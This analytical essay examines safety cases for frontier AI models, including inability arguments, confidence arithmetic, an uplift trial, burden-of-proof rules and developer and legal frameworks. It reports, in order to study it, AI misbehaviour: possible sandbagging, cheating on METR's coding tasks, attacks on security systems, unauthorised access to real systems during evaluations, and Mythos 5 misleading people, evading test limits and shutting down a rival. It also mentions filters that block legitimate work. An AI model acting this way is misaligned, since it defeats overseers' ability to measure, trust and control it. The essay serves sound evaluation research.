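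*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument for frontier AI models. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that protective measures would stop it (control), that it would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety (deference). Control arguments assume that the model could do harm, so they depend on how well the developer can contain it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an early inability argument. The argument lists "red lines", capabilities the model must not have, and gives evidence that the model has not crossed any of them. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such a case would be sufficient.

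### An inability argument for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work out an inability argument in detail in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, using CAE notation. The argument's top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They avoid a numerical limit because they think that nobody can yet reliably compare a frontier model's risk with one, and that a number would suggest more rigour than the method has. They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable given the model's benefits.

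The top claim has two subclaims:

- The model would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- The model poses no risk of novel attacks, meaning AI-enabled attacks unlike any seen before.

The side-claim that these subclaims cover every kind of attack needs no evidence, because an attack is either conventional or novel by definition. The step is therefore deductive, but the subclaim about novel attacks has to cover every attack that nobody has thought of.

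For conventional attacks, developers first list "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no expertise in security uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The subclaim is false if the AI model raises this person's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. Developers can't try this on a real power grid, so they use "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the AI model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The argument then depends on four claims:

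| Subject | Claim | Main support | Doubt recorded in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk models | The list covers the attacks that matter | Expert research and outside review | Governments may keep serious attacks secret |
| Exercises | A model that does badly at them would be little help in a real attack | Experiments with people, and expert judgment | Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose exercises that the model fails |
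| Score | The model did no better than an apprentice | Test results and an independent check | None |
| Effort | The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they used | Attackers may have better training data or unpublished techniques |

The score is close to a simple observation, much like Bloomfield and Rushby's "measured claim". The other three claims determine whether the score is evidence about safety, and all the recorded doubts concern those three claims.

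Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous in other risk models. This inductive step may be weaker for AI than for people, because an AI model may fail at something people find easy and still succeed at something they find hard.

For novel attacks, the template relies on the developer's ability to react. The evidence should show that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can quickly take the model offline. Even if all this is true, it shows only that the developer might limit the damage from a novel attack, not that the model "poses no risk of novel attacks". Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have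 strong incentives not to shut down a product. If a developer has published the model so that anyone can copy it, no one can effectively take it offline.

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues treats each claim as completely true once the evidence supports it. They list this as a limitation and suggest assigning probabilities to the claims.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on them. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its lowest estimate was that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 11 hours (METR, 2026). These were general programming tasks, so the result doesn't directly refute an inability claim about cyberattacks. But the template's limit is low, since a model exceeds it by helping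 a non-expert work at an apprentice's level. A developer could probably no longer argue convincingly that a model with such programming ability stays below it.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took up the suggestion about probabilities. They used Assurance 2.0 to expand part of the argument about novel attacks, starting from the claim that it takes at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. This has three subclaims:

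- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within the next five days.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

Each subclaim rests on one piece of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. With the side-claim that joins the three subclaims, this makes seven components. If the assessor has the same confidence p in each and multiplies them, 95% confidence in the seven-day claim requires

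p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

Adding up the doubts also gives about 99.3%. In a less favourable example, the assessor has 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three subclaims given their evidence, and some doubt about the side-claims. The product is only 20%, and adding up the doubts leaves no confidence.

Barrett and colleagues think that 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any of these components. For example, a successful drill is evidence that staff know how to take the model offline, but the claim also requires executives to give the order within a day, at great cost to their company. The seven components are also only a small part of the safety case, so each would need an even higher probability in the full case.

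Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these two rules for general use, but this makes little difference to the seven-day claim. The developer has to detect the attack before responding to it, and the newer rule for such sequences still multiplies probabilities. The conditional probabilities it uses may be somewhat higher, since a company that detects attacks quickly is probably also well prepared to respond.

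The newer rules could make a large difference elsewhere in the case. Suppose a developer has 95% confidence in each of ten independent claims about different kinds of conventional attack. Multiplying these gives 60% confidence that all ten claims hold, but if each kind accounts for a tenth of the risk, the rule for separate hazards gives an average of 95%. However, an average assumes that the dangers arise in fixed proportions, whereas attackers choose their methods and will tend to use any kind of attack the model can help with. The 60% figure is therefore a better guide to whether the model could help attackers.

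Another part of the expanded argument concerns how much harm could occur in the seven days. Its premise is that no past novel attack caused more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection, and its conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack won't either. This inference requires a side-claim that AI-enabled attacks would do damage no faster than earlier ones, which is one of the main uncertainties.

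Any gap in the monitoring would leave a residual doubt, and Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers may be unable to assess the risk it poses when nobody can foresee the attacks. Developers rely on monitoring because they can't predict the attacks, but they would need to predict them to some extent to judge whether a gap is acceptable. They could possibly argue instead that society could withstand such an attack and recover from it, but this would need evidence about much more than the AI model.

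### Probabilities from a panel of language models

The calculation also needs a probability for each component. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. They replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds and stopped early if its estimates were close enough. In the final figure, the researchers gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

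They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's human forecasts did. This is encouraging, but the test used a single set of questions, and most had little to do with AI safety cases.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of the eight doubts in the cyber template was to be justified. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the concern that a scheming model could hide its abilities even when testers trained it to show them. If the doubts were independent, the chance that none was justified would be less than one in 3,000 by these estimates. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the doubts before finishing a real safety case.

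Ten runs of the procedure gave similar results, which Barrett and colleagues consider a major advantage over human judgment. But copies of one model share the same training and probably make the same mistakes, even when they play different roles, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The seven similar estimates may also mean that the panel gives about the same answer to any plausible doubt. And unlike a Metaculus question, "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" has no set date when the answer will be known. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining language models with human experts, who could at least explain why one doubt is more serious than another.

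### A trial that found no significant difference

An inability argument is more convincing if people in a trial do no better with an AI model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, so the trial suits a claim about what a model can do without safeguards.

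Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

A trial can easily miss a real effect if few people succeed in either group, so a developer who cites this result has only limited evidence that the models gave no uplift (an increase in what people can do). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

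If the models had no effect, a test at the usual 5% significance level would find no significant increase at least 95% of the time. If the models doubled the odds, the test would still find no significant increase about 64% of the time. A null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the models have no effect as if they double the odds. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would become about 60% confident in "no effect". Good's measure of evidential weight gives log₁₀(0.95/0.64), or 0.17, which is very weak support.

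Someone arguing that the models are dangerous could cite the same trial. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with language models got at least that far. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a slight disadvantage, no effect or a large benefit.

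The pooled estimate gives different support to different claims:

| Claim about success at a typical task | Approximate confidence |
|---|---|
| Language models do not increase it | 15% |
| They increase it by less than half | 59% |
| They less than double it | 87% |
| They less than triple it | 99% |

The first row uses a figure from Hong and colleagues. The other rows follow from their interval if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The trial is some evidence against a claim of "no uplift" but strong evidence for a claim of "less than triple". A developer therefore needs to say how much uplift would be unacceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

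Even the stronger support applies only to the models and people in the trial. Participants began with models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week. In a safety case for a later model, the age of the tested models would be an undermining defeater, as it would be if the shutdown software's testers had used an old version. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Two in five never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, real attackers would face further obstacles, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project.

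### Doubts that affect many tests at once

A developer can answer doubts about one trial by running another, but this doesn't help if the same problem affects both. An AI model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging would be an undercutting defeater for every low score, because a low score would no longer indicate a lack of ability.

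Suppose a developer runs ten dangerous-capability tests, and a dangerous model has a 10% chance of appearing harmless on each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it appears harmless on all ten is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises the tests and holds back on all of them, the chance that it appears harmless on all ten is at least 5%. With only two tests it would be about 6%, so the other eight reduce it by only about one percentage point.

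Goemans and colleagues include sandbagging in their template, although in 2024 they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main safeguard is to train the model further on examples of successful solutions, which should make it harder for the model to hide an ability. They accept that this could fail if the examples suit the model badly or the model resists the training. The safeguard is still useful because, unlike an ordinary test, it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

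Anthropic (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, considered a future model whose test results leave its developers unable to rule out strategic sandbagging. They might have other reasons to believe that the model is honest, but they could no longer rely on a simple inability argument. Such an argument therefore needs a supporting claim that the model can't or won't hide what it can do. This is hard to test, because a model that can sandbag could also deliberately do badly on a test of sandbagging.

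Models can also distort results by cheating. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. R&D World reported how much the estimate depended on the treatment of these attempts:

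| Treatment of attempts with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. A model that exploits a loophole hasn't shown whether it can do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as either a success or a failure could be wrong. Leaving out such attempts removes results from some of the most informative tasks, which is partly why the interval is so wide.

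Suppose a developer's inability argument required a time horizon below 40 hours. The model would meet that limit under METR's usual rule but exceed it under the other two treatments. For an inability argument, the cautious choice is to count doubtful attempts as successes, because the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the model. For someone deciding whether to rely on the model's work, the cautious choice is to count them as failures. The testers face the same kind of choice as the pathologists in the dioxin study.

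To settle the matter, the testers would need to close the loopholes or examine how the model reached each answer, since adding more tasks with similar loopholes would not be enough. METR had access to the model's written reasoning, but it was still unclear how best to treat the attempts. The cheating is also evidence against any argument that the model is trustworthy, because the model broke rules that its testers had set.

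METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The post was still unflattering to the model, which suggests that the approval requirement did not prevent criticism. But a reviewer of a safety case would want to know whether OpenAI had asked METR to remove anything.

### The critique from safety engineers

Some safety engineers think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that the good record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust them for AI if developers leave out the practices behind that record. This is a fair challenge to Clymer and colleagues and to Buhl and colleagues, who both cite the record.

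The main complaint is that these safety cases begin too late. To judge whether an engine is safe, aircraft engineers rely on design decisions made throughout its development to prevent or limit failures, as well as on its final tests. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. For example, a developer worried about chemical or biological weapons could consider what goes into the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

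They also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is sufficient. The criticism is justified, because monitoring and emergency plans do not by themselves show that there is no risk. The expanded version by Barrett and colleagues supplies some of the missing argument. The critique is less fair in another respect, because the template does require monitoring and revision after release. However, the template lacks an account of how the developer made the model safer in the first place.

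Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a GSN diagram that covers two dangers: a model that can help people make weapons of mass destruction, and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the diagram calls for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This gives reviewers more to examine than final test results, but developers would still depend on tests to find out whether many of the controls work. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But if the model had learned to recognise the tests, the measured rate could fall more than the rate in real use.

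Their treatment of extreme risks is also incomplete. They observe that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to make the risk infinite, and suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem. But ALARP helps only after someone has put a finite limit on the possible loss. If the loss is infinite, no finite cost of a further precaution is grossly disproportionate, so the developer could never stop adding precautions.

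### Whether safety cases harm reasoning

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that companies should focus on publishing risk reports, which compile the evidence for and against current and near-future catastrophic risk. He fears that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking by putting them "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe", a worry that resembles Leveson's about confirmation bias. He also expects that companies would write poor safety cases, and that pointing this out would not be enough to make anyone act.

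A commenter on Redwood Research's blog replied that a different title would hardly make authors more willing to discuss extreme dangers. This is plausible if their reluctance comes from commercial pressure, which would affect the document under either title. It is less convincing if the problem is where researchers look for evidence, because those who have to describe risks may look in different places from those who have to argue for safety.

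Greenblatt and Feakins and colleagues disagree less than the title of Greenblatt's essay suggests. Greenblatt thinks developers should say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and that a risk report could include a safety case along with criticism of it. Feakins and colleagues agree that a safety case can become a paper exercise, but reply that a proper one collects evidence about risks throughout development, so its authors can't simply look for reassuring results at the end. This reply works only if a company follows the method, and the Nimrod team, which also had a list of hazards, left many of them open.

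Habli, Hawkins and others propose a broader alternative in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), where BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". They want a safety case to cover the whole system and the setting in which people use it, to weigh safety alongside other ethical concerns, and to build on established safety practice. A broader case would make it harder to hide a danger by testing only the model, but it would also be longer and harder to review. The people who write it would still have an interest in the outcome, so it would need independent critics as much as a narrow case does.

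One advantage of a safety case over a risk report is that the developer has to commit to a claim that can fail. A risk report on GPT-5.6 Sol could list METR's three estimates and leave readers to interpret them. If a safety case required a time horizon below 40 hours, the same estimates would not support its claim, and someone would have to decide whether to release the model anyway.

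## How AI developers and regulators decide

When tests of a frontier AI model are inconclusive, the decision about safeguards depends on the burden of proof. A developer can add safeguards once the evidence shows that the model has a dangerous capability, or keep them in place until the evidence rules the capability out. Both rules turn uncertain evidence into a yes or a no, but when the evidence neither establishes the capability nor rules it out, only the second rule requires safeguards.

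### Proof of danger and proof of safety

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the developer needs 95% confidence to call the model dangerous, it will add no safeguards. If it needs 95% confidence to call the model safe, it will add them. For any probability between 5% and 95%, the decision depends on where the burden of proof lies. Weighing gains against losses usually favours requiring proof of safety, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a catastrophe, though they still do some. In a reply that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that his company's biological filters block enough legitimate work for biologists to joke about them.

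Anthropic adopted a version of the cautious rule in October 2024. It began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each danger threshold, instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards.

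The cautious rule becomes harder to satisfy as models improve. One successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, but a failed attempt may only show that the testers used poor prompts or that the model held back. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. As a precaution in case its decision was wrong, the company also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

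A developer can also set a warning level below the dangerous one. Google DeepMind did this in the framework quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). When a model reaches an "alert threshold", the company's governance bodies review and approve a response plan. Google DeepMind already conducted safety case reviews before releasing models at critical capability levels. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

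### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI applied the cautious rule to the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

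- It can find previously unknown security flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it had firmly established that the model met the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Requiring proof of danger first could have delayed these precautions by 25 days.

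The September decision also shows how much judgment a binary threshold can involve. Astra scored 100% on a test of whether it could exploit known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a program that runs code in web browsers. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

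These results prove that Astra can defeat some strong defences. The first condition requires it to do so in "many" systems, but OpenAI gives no number, so OpenAI's experts had to judge whether a few impressive successes were representative. They could reasonably conclude that they were, since attackers have been testing browsers and operating systems for decades, but another assessor might have wanted more examples.

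Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, it had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for release. It concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a standard with no numerical limit. In tests with prompts designed to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. But attackers can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

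1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The real chance of harm should be lower, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and investigates suspicious accounts. But the refusal rate alone isn't enough evidence that the risk is small.

OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't prove that Astra's rate is zero. Even if 100 independent tests produced no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

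OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Only a group of testers initially had access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

### Permission to continue training

A model can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. But agents in a test may run without those safeguards, so a safety case that covers only release would have missed the danger.

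In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. It had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and had held back certain larger runs for future versions longer. On 28 August it restarted the largest of these after putting new safety and security requirements in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. Training was therefore subject to its own yes-or-no decision.

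### When Anthropic would stop

Anthropic previously committed, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development and deployment in the policies of all three developers it compared.

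The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, changed both the standard and Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic now prefers to ask for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained rather than list required safeguards, which it found too rigid for future models. For example, the developer of a model that could help people make known biological weapons should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is close to asking for a safety case. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, which is also a drawback of replacing DO-178C's objectives with a custom-made argument.

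These standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
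- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when commercial pressure to continue is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment.

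Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more favourable, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. Both points can be true. The new policy may describe Anthropic's likely behaviour more accurately, but it gives outsiders fewer grounds to say the company has broken its word.

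### Thresholds that change

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, combines three yes-or-no verdicts with one verdict of degree:

| Subject | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Treated as met |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Not met |
| Automation of AI research and development | Not met |
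| Catastrophic harm from misalignment | Risk is "low" |

The verdict on novel weapons rests partly on an inability argument. Anthropic had found weaknesses in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it considered disqualifying, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. The argument holds only if a team of weapon-makers would need the capabilities the model lacks.

The definition of the threshold matters as much as the test results. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold was whether a model could significantly help people make novel weapons. Anthropic then changed it to whether the model could "functionally substitute" for scarce, world-leading experts. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that experts are only one of many obstacles to making such a weapon. Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the danger it has in mind.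 Either way, a finding of "not met" in September means something different from the same finding in April.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for AI research twice since February. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles in a way that researchers can plausibly attribute largely to automation and that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

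Nobody can measure the rate of progress exactly. Suppose researchers estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as normal, with a standard error of 0.3. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 16% chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. Researchers who required proof of danger would conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold, while those who required proof of safety would say they could not rule out that it had.

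In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for AI research and that its research capabilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. METR's outside review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. That finding would be enough to trigger precautions under a rule that requires proof of safety, but not under one that requires proof of danger.

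### What "low" means

Anthropic rates misalignment risk by degree. In February 2026, it rated the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and in July it still rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low". In August, its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, raised the rating to "low". The system card for Opus 5.5 repeated this rating.

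ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes Anthropic's one-level increase in its frontier AI risk assessment to the models' behaviour in tests. Mythos 5 sometimes misled people about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. In an experiment where several agents competed for resources, it shut down a rival. The controlled tests were designed to bring out bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

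The August report is organised much like a safety case, but most of its claims express a degree of likelihood:

| Claim | Degree |
|---|---|
| The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| They have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| Precautions would prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Likely |
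| Precautions would prevent catastrophic harm from unnoticed pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| Anthropic has considered the threats adequately | Stated without a degree |

The last claim has the same role as the shutdown case's side-claim that there are no other hazards. If Anthropic has missed an important threat, low risk estimates for the other threats don't show that the total risk is low.

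Anthropic supports "very unlikely" in the second row with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of the actual training, and an alignment assessment. Two of these make unnoticed misalignment "unlikely" and two make it only "somewhat unlikely", so the overall conclusion is stronger than any one of them supports alone.

That can be valid if the lines of evidence are independent. For illustration, suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that an assessor begins at 50%. Multiplying the odds from all four gives

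(20/80)² × (35/65)² ≈ 0.018

or a probability of about 1.8%. But if all four could fail for the same reason, the true figure might be no better than 20%. Anthropic lists one possible common cause among its limitations, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of an earlier "very low" rating, arguing that the evidence didn't justify that much reassurance. It doesn't claim that the model was unsafe. One concern is that the AI models judging Opus 4.8 were very similar to it and might have shared its blind spots.

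An assessor can also miss evidence that already exists. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three. The fourth involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, so its February rating of Opus 4.6 did not take the incident into account. The incident might not have changed the rating, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

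Experience can't easily show whether a risk is "low" or "very low". Suppose "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in a year and "low" means 1%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 99.9% or 99%, so such a year is almost no evidence for one rating over the other. Outsiders have to check the evidence and reasoning behind the rating instead.

The change of rating also has no automatic consequence under Anthropic's policy, whereas in aviation a more severe classification reduces the permitted failure rate or adds software objectives. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report why the benefits justify the risks, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that explanation is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors create similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

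Anthropic's procedural commitments are easier to check. The company has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, disclose that it has made redactions, and show the full version to at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether it followed its main procedures. That review can establish that Anthropic published a report on time, but not that the risk is low.

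### What the law asks

The laws build on the developers' own policies. According to GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the legal requirements in California and the EU.

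The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable. They can either define tiers of model capability or justify other criteria. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the possibility that their tests underestimate the model.

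A company that has signed the code may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them. The decision is binary, and the burden of proof is on the developer, as it is on the operator of a nuclear plant. But the developer also proposes the criteria, so the rigor of the decision depends heavily on whether regulators challenge weak ones.

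California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The act defines catastrophic risk partly by the scale of a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It does not set a maximum probability for such an incident. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that rates a risk "low" therefore need not prove that the rating is correct, but it should be able to show reasonable grounds for it.

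These duties may not cover everything a developer does with a model before release. OpenAI applies its governance framework to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might evade human oversight. The Hugging Face incident shows why internal use matters too.

### How sure an auditor has to be

Company auditors distinguish two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state a positive opinion, for example that a company's accounts are accurate in all important respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and say only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest otherwise.

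The two forms resemble the two burdens of proof. A limited-assurance report stays favourable unless the auditors find a problem, while reasonable assurance requires positive support for the conclusion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's risk report contains a serious error. If a light review would catch 40% of such errors and never raise a false alarm, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 13%. A deeper review that catches 90% would reduce it to about 2%. Both reviewers could report finding no serious error, but the deeper review's report would deserve more trust.

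METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report differed in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from that review, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on anything removed.

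Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's own judgment of uncertain evidence can therefore determine whether an external review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, which is a useful safeguard if the trust is willing to disagree with management.

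In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, proposed a finer scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Like aviation's Design Assurance Levels, they grade the work done to support a conclusion. But aviation regulators also specify which level each severity of failure requires, and AI regulators would need a similar rule to prevent developers from choosing a light audit for a dangerous model.
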